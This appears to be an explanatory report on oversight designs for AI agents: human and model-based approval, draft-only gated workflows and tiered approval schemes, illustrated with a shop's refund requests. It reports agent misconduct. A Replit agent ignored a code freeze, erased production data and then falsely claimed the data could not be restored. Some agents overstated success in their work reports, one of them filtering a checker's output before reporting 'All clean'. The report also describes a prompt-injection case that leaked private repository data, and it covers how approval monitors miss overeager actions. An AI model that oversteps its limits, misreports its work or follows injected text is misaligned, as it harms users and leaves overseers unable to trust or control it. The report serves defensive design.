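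A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting harmless but incorrect requests and blocking them before they take effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, along with recording how quickly reviewers answer and how often they refuse or edit a request. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. The approval rate alone cannot show whether this is happening, because it may rise when the agent improves as well as when reviewers get careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) faces this problem in explaining why reviewers approved more agent-written code as they gained experience. With planted errors, the company knows the right answer, so it can tell when a reviewer has wrongly approved a request.

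### Approval by a model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a language model that checks actions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended it to every plan. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project.
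2. For anything else, the checker first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. In tests on real company traffic, this stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. The checker reasons at more length about each flagged action, which reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4%.
4. If the checker blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

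The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent cannot use its explanations to persuade the checker, and text injected into a document does not reach the checker directly. As in the earlier test of 15 models as approvers, the agent's own account of an action is a poor basis for approving it.

The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The process also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

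In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). Inattentive reviewers add almost nothing as a second check, although attentive ones might add a lot.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode involved severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

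Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to go outside the sandbox. OpenAI reports that Codex stops to ask a person for approval about 200 times less often with this reviewer, which approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. Daniel Vaughan's *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figure that the reviewer catches 90.3% of overeager actions. OpenAI tested safety partly on synthetic examples because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

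An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. When the agents proposed actions outside the permitted scope, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of them, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions.

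The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old files for a range of projects without saying whose files, and under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. After the researchers added a sentence stating the scope, the checkers approved only 8–26% of the same 132 actions, and the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Stating the scope worked better than using a stronger checker, which did not consistently help.

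These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89% figure, which came from clearly dangerous commands. An automated approver can detect a destructive command fairly well, but it often cannot determine whether a plausible action is what the user meant.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

The case for automated approvers is strong where the alternative is a tired user clicking "yes". A model costs little, is available at any hour, and in Anthropic's experiment did not get worse as sessions grew longer. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

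A model lacks some of the information a good reviewer has. The person who asked to delete old files knows whose files they meant, and a manager may remember that the same customer reported an empty box last month. The shop could write some of this down as rules or supply it as data, but more data can carry more injected text. Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of letting a checker read the tools' output, which auto mode leaves out. When the scope was stated, a common checking procedure run on several models wrongly approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without the output and 4% with it. Often only the output showed who owned the job. The checker's input contained no injected text, so the test did not measure the security risk of reading the output. Trusted code could reduce this risk by looking up the owner and passing only that fact to the checker.

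Even a reviewer that has been given the rules can still approve poorly authorised actions. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. For most of these, it cited the action's small size or reversibility. A $40 refund to the wrong person is also small, but the shop has not authorised it. A policy engine could refuse every action that lacks authorisation, regardless of the model's risk rating.

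Human and model approval also differ in who answers for the decision. A manager who approves C can explain the decision and lose the right to make others. When a model approves it, responsibility stays with whoever chose to rely on the model. Companies already accept this arrangement for rules that approve small refunds. It is harder to accept when approval is meant to provide an independent human judgment, so Microsoft's approval design does not count a model's output as a person's approval.

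The shop could let a model reject suspicious requests or send them to a manager, but not give the final approval for C or D. Its mistakes would then cause delays more often than they lost money. For low-risk actions, where people would barely read the prompt, the model could approve requests within limits that the policy engine enforces. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) supports a similar division of labour for phone permissions. Models that had information about a user's preferences matched that user's decisions about 70% of the time, and the researchers suggest leaving uncertain cases to the user.

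### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy. The article does not generally require a person to approve every action. A button that nobody has the time or knowledge to use would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

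These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that only handles refunds and invoices probably falls outside the high-risk category, but one that also assesses which customers can pay in instalments might not.

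## Agents that only draft requests

A person's refusal stops an action only if the agent cannot act without approval. Many agents can, because their software holds the credentials for the action and only pauses to ask first. If a bug skips the pause or a user turns prompts off, the action goes ahead. A draft-only agent can read data and propose actions, but it has no credentials to carry them out. A separate process, called a gated workflow, holds the credentials. It validates each draft, obtains any approval the draft needs and executes the action. If nobody answers the request for approval, the draft waits or expires, and the agent has no other way to carry out the action.

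### Who holds the key

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent had too much power. A coding agent on Replit, a service for building software, was working on a project for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, it ran a command that erased live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Its development credential also worked on the production database. The agent then falsely reported that the data could not be restored. A draft-only agent could have proposed the same command but would have had no credential to run it.

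*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform on which agents can act themselves. Each agent runs under a scientist's own identity and uses that person's token to submit computing jobs, and the scientist can require approval for actions that change something. The computing facility can trace every job to a person, and the agent can do no more than that person is allowed to do. This is reasonable for people who run agents on their own work. But if the approval control failed, the agent could still do anything the scientist is allowed to do. The shop's agent takes requests from strangers, so the shop has more reason to keep the key out of its agent's reach.

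The boundary between the two designs is blurry. Every tool call is a kind of draft, but in an ordinary agent the code around the model sends it directly to the payment processor. Agent Step-Up's gateway keeps the key on another machine and waits for the manager's signature, so it works as a gated workflow.

Separating the agent from the key moves the power to act to the workflow, where a bug could still cause a refund that nobody approved. But the workflow is ordinary code that follows the same steps every time, so a customer's arguments cannot make it skip one.

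### Request C as a draft

For the $4,000 refund to a new bank account, the agent fills in a form with fixed fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund |
| Conversation | 90417 |
| Order | 58213 |
| Amount | $4,000.00 |
| Destination | Bank account ending 7731 |
| Agent's note | Customer says the original card is closed |

The customer entered the full account number on the shop's website, so the model never has to copy it. The form has no field for the customer's identity, the price of the order or a manager's approval, because the workflow gets these from the shop's own records. It then proceeds as follows:

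1. The workflow checks the draft against a schema, a definition of which fields the form has and what each may contain. It rejects a draft with a missing field, an extra one or an amount that isn't a number.
2. It confirms that the conversation, order and bank account exist. The software that started the agent recorded the conversation number, and the workflow rejects the draft if the number on the form differs. It finds the customer from the login session and checks that they own the order.
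3. It looks up the price paid, earlier refunds, the state of the return and whether the shop has paid this customer at this account before.
4. It sends these facts to the policy engine, which escalates the refund.
5. It asks the customer for fresh proof of identity, then chooses a finance manager from a list the agent cannot edit. The manager approves this exact refund on a trusted display.
6. Just before paying, the workflow checks the important facts again.
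7. It pays with its own credentials and attaches a unique payment number. Processors commonly treat a second request with the same number as a repeat, not a new payment.
8. It asks the processor what happened and writes a receipt with the approver's name, the facts it checked and the processor's reference number.

The payment number in step 7 lets the workflow safely repeat a request if the connection drops after the processor has paid. Zhou and Zhang describe the problem this addresses, in which a program retries an operation without knowing whether the first attempt worked.

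The receipt compares the workflow's intended action with what the processor reports. According to UT Austin's slides, an agent's own report is not evidence of what happened. For example, the Replit agent made a false claim about the damage it had caused.

The slides recommend that a failed check return the reason, the current state of the records and a proposed new draft. The agent can then, for example, tell the customer that the order number was wrong and prepare a corrected refund, which goes through all the steps again.

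### Dual control and saved plans

Banks separated proposing from acting long before they had AI agents. Under dual control, one employee enters a payment and another releases it, and the bank's software blocks the same login from doing both. This protects the bank from one person's mistake or fraud, but not from two people who collude or from a second employee who releases payments without reading them.

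A draft-only agent takes the first employee's role. Dual control then requires one person to instruct the agent and another to release its work. If the shop's bookkeeper tells the agent to draft a supplier payment and then approves the draft, one person has controlled both steps.

Software engineers already work similarly with tools such as Terraform, which creates and changes cloud servers, databases and networks. Terraform compares a written description of the desired system with its record of the existing one and produces a plan that lists what it will create, change or destroy. An engineer can save the plan to a file, have a colleague review it, and then apply that file. If the engineer applies changes without a saved file, Terraform produces a new plan, which may differ from the one the colleague read.

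A company can limit an agent to drafting Terraform plans by giving it read access and keeping the credentials for applying plans in a separate process. Terraform will not apply a saved plan if its own record of the system has changed since it made the plan, but it may not detect a change made outside Terraform, for example through the cloud provider's website.

### GitHub's agentic workflows

GitHub, the code-hosting service, uses the draft-only design for agents that sort bug reports, update documentation and propose code. It put these agentic workflows into public preview in June, according to GitHub (2026). A project's developers write the task in ordinary language and list the kinds of output they permit. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how a run keeps the agent away from the power to write:

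1. The agent runs in an isolated container and can read the project but not change it. Other containers hold the keys for the model and the tools.
2. When the agent wants to post a comment, it calls a tool that only records the request.
3. After the agent has finished, software removes operations the developers did not permit, enforces limits on their number, and strips out secrets and unwanted links.
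4. A separate job with permission to write carries out what remains.

Another job scans the proposals for threats before the last step. GitHub calls this detection "agentic", so it presumably depends on a model's judgement, but the job has no permissions of its own. Fixed rules limit how much a run may create, by default to one issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks), one comment and one set of proposed code changes, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

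The system also restricts where an output can go. Suppose a bug report triggers the agent, and text in the report tells it to comment on a different report. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires the writing job to take the destination from the event that started the run, unless the developers have explicitly allowed the agent to choose one. If the customer has already selected an order, the shop could likewise take the order number from that selection.

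No person has to approve each comment. According to the specification, manual approval of everything creates bottlenecks, so GitHub relies on narrow permissions and fixed checks for minor outputs. The specification acknowledges that an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within these limits. This is a sensible compromise for comments, because a misleading comment is usually easy to delete, but it would be a poor one for request C.

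### Draft pull requests and return of control

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that waits until someone merges it into the project. GitHub also lets authors mark a pull request as a draft, which nobody can merge until its status changes. Coding agents often deliver their work as pull requests. They are draft-only if their credentials let them open a pull request but not merge it or change the main code directly. An agent that runs with a developer's full credentials is not draft-only, even if it always opens pull requests, because it can merge anything the developer can.

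A pull request can have effects before anyone merges it, because many projects run the proposed code to test it. Those tests should not have access to production credentials.

Amazon's return of control applies the same idea to any function. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* illustrates it with a travel assistant. A user in Seattle asks what to do today, and the agent works out that it needs the weather. It sends the function's name, the city and the date to the developer's application, along with an identification number. The application, not the agent, calls the weather service and sends back the result with the same number. The agent then suggests something to do indoors because it is raining.

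If the function issued refunds instead of reporting the weather, the application could run the whole workflow for C before answering. AWS contrasts return of control with user confirmation, a simpler feature in which the application receives the function's name and arguments only to ask the user yes or no. With return of control, the application can also change the arguments, run its own checks or reject the call. But the application needs to include those checks, because if it executes every returned call, the only change is that another program holds the payment key.

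On 30 July 2026, Amazon stopped accepting new customers for the service that introduced this feature. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* names inline functions in AgentCore, Amazon's newer service, as the feature's replacement. Inline functions also pause the agent and return the call to the developer's code.

### How people treat agents' pull requests

The largest body of evidence on what people do with agents' drafts comes from public code projects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 71.5% were merged, 21.6% were closed without merging and the rest were still open. The median time to a decision was less than an hour for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 13 hours for those from GitHub's Copilot.

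These rates do not measure how many of the drafts anyone read. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human authors. The developer who had invoked the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1% of agents' pull requests, whereas 21.5% of human ones had no independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues warn that whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

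Under dual control, a developer who uses an agent to write a change should count as its author, so a second person should approve it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through their user's account, and that same user merged 81% to 95% of the pull requests that were accepted. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those had no written human comment. A developer can read code without commenting, but one project owner took four minutes to merge a change that was supposed to store audio data for reuse and never stored it.

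Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests through their own accounts. Qi and colleagues found that someone other than the agent merged these pull requests in every case where they could identify who did. That person may have been the developer who requested the work, so a merge from a different account doesn't prove independent review. A gated workflow has to record who instructed the agent and exclude that person from the approvers.

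Qi and colleagues also tested whether accepted changes worked by running the software before and after each of 30 merged changes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three helped less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the projects' tests did not cover. The researchers chose changes that they could build and measure, so these numbers aren't a failure rate for all agents' code. Even so, a merge was weak evidence that a change worked as described.

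Acceptance depended heavily on the agent's history with a project. Projects merged 31–37% of performance fixes from agents with little or no track record there, compared with 70% from those with the longest. Trust based on past results is sensible up to a point, but it can also lead reviewers to accept requests automatically. The shop should have a written rule, which people can see and discuss, for how much an agent can refund without review. Otherwise, the limit could rise unnoticed as managers stop reading the requests.

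Acceptance rates also depend on which projects use agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers the kind of code that Terraform applies. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents whose involvement the author had not disclosed, compared with 78.9% from humans. Within the same project, though, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for undisclosed agents than for humans, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agents. Maintainers therefore seem to accept agents' changes somewhat less readily than human ones.

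Evidence on what happens after a merge is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 11.5% of human pull requests were reversed within 90 days, compared with 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, when the agents used much older models. Kraishan identified reversals from the messages attached to later changes in each pull request's most-edited file. This method misses rewrites that the messages do not identify as reversals, and it may count reversals of other changes.

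*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) summarises a more recent study by Xia and Miller, which followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but was corrected at about one and a half times the rate. Developers can usually correct code after merging it, but the shop may not be able to recover $4,000 from a stranger's bank account. A review process that works for code could therefore be too weak for C.

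### Stale approval

A draft may wait hours for a reviewer, which gives the facts behind it more time to change. Approval becomes stale when the decision no longer fits those facts. Suppose each pending refund has a 0.5% chance per hour of a change that would alter the manager's decision (an invented figure). The chance of at least one such change in *t* hours is

1 − 0.995^*t*

This is 0.5% after one hour, about 8% after a 16-hour night and about 27% after a 64-hour weekend, so a slow queue adds risk as well as delay.

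The change can affect different parts of a request:

- **The balance.** A second refund on the same order, paid while C was waiting, could bring the total above the price.
- **The recipient.** An approved email to a mailing list reaches whoever is on the list when the workflow sends it. The draft should therefore contain the actual addresses.
- **The code.** An agent might add a change to its pull request after a reviewer has approved it. Even if it does not, somebody else may have changed the main code in a way that makes the two versions fail together.

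**Expiry** limits how much can change after approval. In UT Austin's example, an approval lasts 15 minutes. The shop can let a draft wait longer if the approval screen loads current facts when the manager opens it and the 15 minutes start when the manager approves.

A **version check** detects changes within that time. If the shop's database increases an order's version number whenever the record changes, the workflow can save the number at approval and block the payment if it has since changed. For facts that change constantly, a condition works better than an exact match. The shop's bank balance may change every few minutes, but the workflow only needs to check that it still covers $4,000.

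Even after a recheck, something could change before the payment is made. As with refund budgets, the workflow can prevent this for the order itself by checking the order's version and marking it as "refund in progress" in one step. The shop cannot lock outside facts this way, such as whether the customer has just closed the bank account.

When a recheck fails, the workflow needs re-approval. UT Austin's slides recommend preparing a new request and never reusing the old approval for it. The manager's screen should show what has changed, such as the warehouse now reporting an empty box. For code, GitHub can cancel existing approvals when someone adds a change to a pull request, and a project can test the combined version again just before merging.

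### Work that cannot wait as a draft

In some tasks, each action depends on the result of the one before. GitHub's system handles simple cases with placeholders: an agent can propose a new issue and a second one that refers to it, and the job that creates them fills in the real number once the first exists. Placeholders don't help when the agent needs to see a result before drafting the next step, such as whether new software works under real traffic. The workflow could release the software to 1% of users, return the measurements and let the agent draft the next step, although each round takes time.

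Other effects happen as soon as the agent sends a message. If a person had to approve each reply in a live chat, the chat would no longer be live. If the agent writes that $4,000 is on its way while the draft refund is still in the queue, the customer may spend money they don't have. The shop can reduce this risk by having the workflow supply the wording for a refund's status, so the customer reads "waiting for review" until the payment has gone through. The model could still make an unauthorised promise elsewhere in the chat.

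Emergencies also leave no time for drafts to wait for human review. As with step-up verification, narrow rules can let urgent, reversible actions through without review, but then no reviewer will catch a bad draft.

### Misleading drafts and leaked data

A trusted display cannot correct what an agent claims about work it has already done, such as whether its code passed a check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the inaccurate claims in agents' accounts of their own work overstated success. In a less common kind of error, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, which showed only that the check had run, and then reported "All clean." The workflow should run the check itself and show the reviewer the full result.

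The workflow can also accept a false claim from the model. If the refund form had a "return received" field, for example, the model could enter "yes" when the warehouse had received nothing, and the draft would still pass the schema check. The workflow should take the return status from the warehouse's records, just as it should take the account in D from the supplier directory.

A draft-only agent can also do harm through what it reads. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security got an agentic workflow to reveal private data in a public comment. The agent could not write to GitHub directly, but its configuration gave it access to private projects and allowed it to request comments. A filter that removes passwords may miss confidential information written in ordinary sentences.

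The shop should therefore limit what a draft-only agent can read as strictly as what it can propose. When serving Dana, the agent needs her orders and the returns policy, but not other customers' addresses. If a task requires private data from elsewhere, confidentiality labels like those in FIDES can restrict who receives the output.

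## The same requests under each design

A gated workflow is only as good as the checks it runs, and the other designs supply those checks. To compare what each one contributes, suppose that all four requests to the shop are harmful:

- (A) a stranger who has not signed in asks to change the email address on Dana's account;
- (B) a real customer falsely claims that a $40 item arrived broken and asks for a refund to the original card;
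- (C) a customer has returned goods worth $4,000, and a thief using the customer's unlocked laptop asks for the refund to go to the thief's bank account;
- (D) an honest bookkeeper asks the agent to pay an invoice on which a thief has replaced Northfield's account number.

The table shows what would happen if the shop used each design on its own. The results for the draft-only agent are based on the assumption that the workflow executes any draft with complete fields.

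| Design used alone | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating requesters as unverified | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Policy engine | Stopped if the caller's identity comes from a login | Allowed | Held, with nobody to release it | Stopped if the rules accept only accounts in the supplier directory |
| Tracking where data came from | Depends on how the shop labels the requester's message | Allowed | Depends on how the shop labels the requester's message | Stopped if an invoice may not supply the account |
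| Step-up verification | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped unless the thief also has the unlocked phone | Allowed |
| Human approval | Depends on whether the reviewer checks who is asking | Depends on whether the reviewer can check the claim | Depends on whether the reviewer reaches the real customer | Depends on whether the reviewer calls Northfield |
| Draft-only agent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

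The draft-only agent does worst here, although it looks like the most cautious design. Keeping the payment key away from the agent is valuable because every action must then go through the workflow, where the other checks can't be skipped. But a draft that pays $4,000 to a thief can still be well-formed, so the separation alone doesn't stop it.

Human approval is the only design that could stop all four requests, but each time the reviewer has to do more than read the screen. In C, the hardest case, the return is genuine, the amount is correct and a trusted display shows the right account number, so a manager has no obvious reason to refuse. If the manager signs, the receipt will accurately record a mistaken approval.

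D passes both identity checks because the bookkeeper really is the one asking and doesn't know that the account number is false.

In B, the policy engine correctly applies a sensible rule but still pays a dishonest customer, because nothing in the shop's records contradicts the claim. Asking for a photograph might deter some people, but investigating every $40 claim would cost more than it saved. A refund budget would limit the loss but not prevent it.

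Data labels work badly for A and C. Systems such as CaMeL treat the user's request as trusted, so the stranger's new address and the thief's account number would both pass. If the shop instead labelled all customers' messages untrusted, honest customers could not change their own details.

### What each design costs

The figures below come from experiments described in earlier sections. Those experiments used different tasks, so the figures give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the designs.

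| Design | Delay | Human time | Engineering work | Tasks lost | What the shop must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating requesters as unverified | Under 1 ms in Kodathala's test | Account recovery cases | Small: attach the login session to every call | Requests from locked-out owners | The login system |
| Policy engine | About 50 ms for the Open Agent Passport | Writing and testing rules | Moderate: put a check in front of every tool | 20 percentage points with a list of known payees | The rules, and the facts they use |
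| Tracking where data came from | 4 s per task for ToolFence, 75 s for CaMeL | Deciding how far to trust each source | Large | 2 points for ToolFence, 23 for CaMeL | The labels |
| Step-up verification | Seconds if the customer is available, otherwise hours | The customer's | Moderate: connect a second device | No figures | The phone, and the process for registering it |
| Human approval | 16–39 s per decision in one study, plus the queue | The most, and it grows with every request | Moderate: build a trusted display | 8–14% of harmless actions refused in the same study | The display, and the reviewer's attention |
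| Draft-only agent | The time its checks take | None beyond its checks | Large: build and run a separate service | Tasks that need an immediate result | The workflow |

Zhou and Zhang list what each mechanism in their survey depends on, and two conditions recur: the rules or labels have to match what people meant, and every action has to pass through the check.

### Choosing a gate

A gate is anything an action must pass before it goes ahead, such as a rule, a prompt on the customer's phone or a manager's approval. Four questions can help the shop choose one:

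1. Can the shop undo the action? If it can, and somebody would notice a mistake in time, the action can go ahead with a notice to staff. The timing matters. The shop could restore Dana's old email address in a minute, but a thief needs only a few minutes to reset the password through the new one.
2. How much harm could the action do, alone or repeated? If the running total stays within a budget that the shop could afford to lose, rules can decide, even when the action is irreversible. Above the budget, a person should approve. The total has to cover every agent. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two others. Each stays within its own limit of one, and together they buy two.
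3. How well has the shop verified the requester? Without a login, the shop should refuse anything that depends on who is asking. If the login is old and the possible harm is large, it should ask for fresh proof.
4. Did untrusted data shape the action? If so, the workflow should replace the untrusted value with one from the shop's own records, or somebody should confirm it through a route that the data did not supply.

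Reversibility and harm determine how much checking an action needs, and identity and data determine which check would help. For instance, a second manager's approval adds little to D if both managers see only the planted account number.

| Request | Can the shop undo it? | Possible harm | Requester | Untrusted data | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, but perhaps too late | Loss of the account | Must sign in | No | Confirmation through a contact point already on file |
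| B | Rarely | $40, or $250 in 30 days | Signed in | Only the customer's claim | Policy engine alone |
| C | Rarely | $4,000 | Login five hours old | Only the customer's claim | Step-up, then a manager |
| D | Rarely | The whole invoice | Signed in | The account number | Account from the supplier directory, or a call to Northfield |

Before adding a gate, the shop should look for a safer way to do the same job. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. If an agent picks an intrusive plan, the shop can grant only the permissions that plan needs and still grant more than the task requires. In C, the agent could first propose a refund to the original card. If the card is still active, this would repay an honest customer without giving a thief anything.

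### Published schemes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), OWASP and several governments have published advice on the same choice. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers: autonomous, notify and approve. Developers write the tiers as Cedar rules, which the gateway enforces. AWS's separate security guidance also recommends fixed rules for selecting risky actions, but it divides actions differently.

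In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. CISA, a US co-author, announced the publication on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

| Scheme | Agent acts alone | Middle tier | Strictest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, reliability guidance | Low-risk, reversible actions | Medium-risk actions go ahead and staff know about them | A person approves high-risk or irreversible actions |
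| AWS, security guidance | Reading data | One reviewer approves low-risk changes | Stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Several agents approve moderate-stakes actions | Several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions |

The two AWS pages treat request B differently. Under the reliability guidance, a $40 refund might count as medium-risk and go ahead with a notice. Under the security guidance, it is a financial transaction, so a person has to approve it. A shop that followed the security guidance literally would send every small refund to a manager, which encourages the rubber-stamping that the same page warns against. The reliability guidance has a similar problem if being irreversible is enough to require approval, since the shop can rarely take back a refund or an email.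 A budget for small irreversible losses avoids both problems.

The agencies are the most cautious. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out C and D. But they also describe how people should approve high-impact actions, advice that would be unnecessary if agents never handled such work.

Their middle tier is the weakest part of the scheme because agents that read the same text can make the same mistake. AWS warns against this dependence when a model rates risk, and recommends that fixed logic make the final decision. A second agent is more useful if it can stop an action but not release one.

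The sources also disagree about what reviewers should see. Both AWS pages recommend showing them the agent's reasoning, but *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the risk that confident, polished explanations will mislead people into approving harmful actions. Kodathala and colleagues' tests support OWASP's view, because removing the explanation stopped most of the attacks that had fooled a trusting simulated approver. The shop could build the approval screen from its own records and keep the agent's reasoning for later investigations.

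OWASP leaves the tiers to each organisation. Its *General controls* recommends writing down the levels of oversight and the actions an agent may never take alone, then enforcing both in technical policy. According to OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, developers can put human approval either inside the tool or in a downstream system. For C, the downstream system is better because an approval step inside the tool may run on the same machine as the agent.

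The US standards agency NIST has no scheme to compare yet. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI, which a September executive order told agencies to call "super intelligence". On 20 October, the page still listed single agents and multi-agent systems as proposed topics, and the only outline available covered predictive AI.

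In every scheme with tiers, people choose the tier. The agencies state this most directly, advising that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

### One design for the shop

The shop can combine the six designs in one gated workflow. The agent reads only what the conversation requires, holds no payment key and submits drafts. For each draft, the workflow does the following:

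1. It takes the requester's identity from the login session and refuses the draft if there is none.
2. It checks the form and fills in the sensitive values from the shop's records, including the price, the status of the return and the supplier's account.
3. It asks the policy engine, which also applies the refund budgets. If the engine allows the draft, the workflow goes straight to step 6.
4. If the engine escalates a customer's refund, the workflow asks for fresh proof of identity on a phone that the customer registered earlier. The prompt shows the exact refund.
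5. It asks a manager who did not make the request, using a trusted display and an approval tied to the exact action.
6. It checks the important facts again, reserves the amount and pays. The payment account has its own daily limit, which the workflow cannot change.
7. It stores a receipt and notifies the customer through a contact point on file.

Account changes such as A follow the same steps, except that a confirmation through an old contact point replaces the payment controls. D skips step 4, which applies only to customers' refunds.

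Some of the steps have to happen in this order. The rules depend on who is asking and what the shop's records contain, so identity and records come before the policy engine. The second check of the facts comes after the manager's decision because the facts may change while the draft waits.

Cost determines the rest. If the checks refuse requests independently of one another, the average cost is lowest when they run in increasing order of

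cost of the check ÷ share of requests it refuses

Suppose, using invented figures, that the rules cost almost nothing and deny 30% of large refunds, a phone prompt costs $1 and stops 10%, and a manager's review costs $2 and stops 5%. Dividing each check's cost by the fraction it stops gives about 0, 10 and 40. Running the checks in that order costs 0.7 × ($1 + 0.9 × $2) = $1.96 per request. Moving the rules to the end raises this to $2.80. Asking the manager before the customer would add only about 10 cents, so the better reason to ask the customer first is that the manager then knows whether the customer has seen and accepted the account number.

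The workflow has to make a new decision on each draft, using current permissions. The agencies describe a support agent whose permissions the system checks only when the agent starts up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the permission decisions made at startup, and the attacker eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Restrictions can also disappear between components. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. But the credential grants only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service would accept any recipient. The shop's payment key is probably too broad in the same way, so the shop should ask the processor for the narrowest key it offers.

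Surapani and colleagues require every consequential action to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated, and to remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably did all three. The receipt and the notice in step 7 serve the third requirement, since customers can't dispute a refund they don't know about.

### Which failures the design survives

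Each row of this table starts with one failure and shows what would still limit the damage.

| Failure | What still limits the harm | Second failure that would defeat the design |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows an injected instruction | The agent has no payment key, and account numbers come from records | A rule that accepts an account number from a document |
| A thief has the customer's session | The prompt on the customer's phone | The thief also has the phone, unlocked |
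| A rule permits too much | The daily limit on the payment account | A daily limit larger than the shop can afford to lose |
| The manager approves without reading | The rules, the records and the customer's fresh proof | A false record, such as a return that never arrived |
| Somebody puts a false account in the supplier directory | A manager reviews the first payment to any new account | The manager does not call the supplier |
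| Somebody takes over the workflow | The daily limit, which only a different login can change | The attacker has that login too |

The policy engine decides whether steps 4 and 5 happen, so a bad rule can skip both. If a careless edit allowed refunds to any account, request C would go through without involving the customer's phone or the manager. The daily limit is therefore outside the engine, where the same edit cannot remove it.

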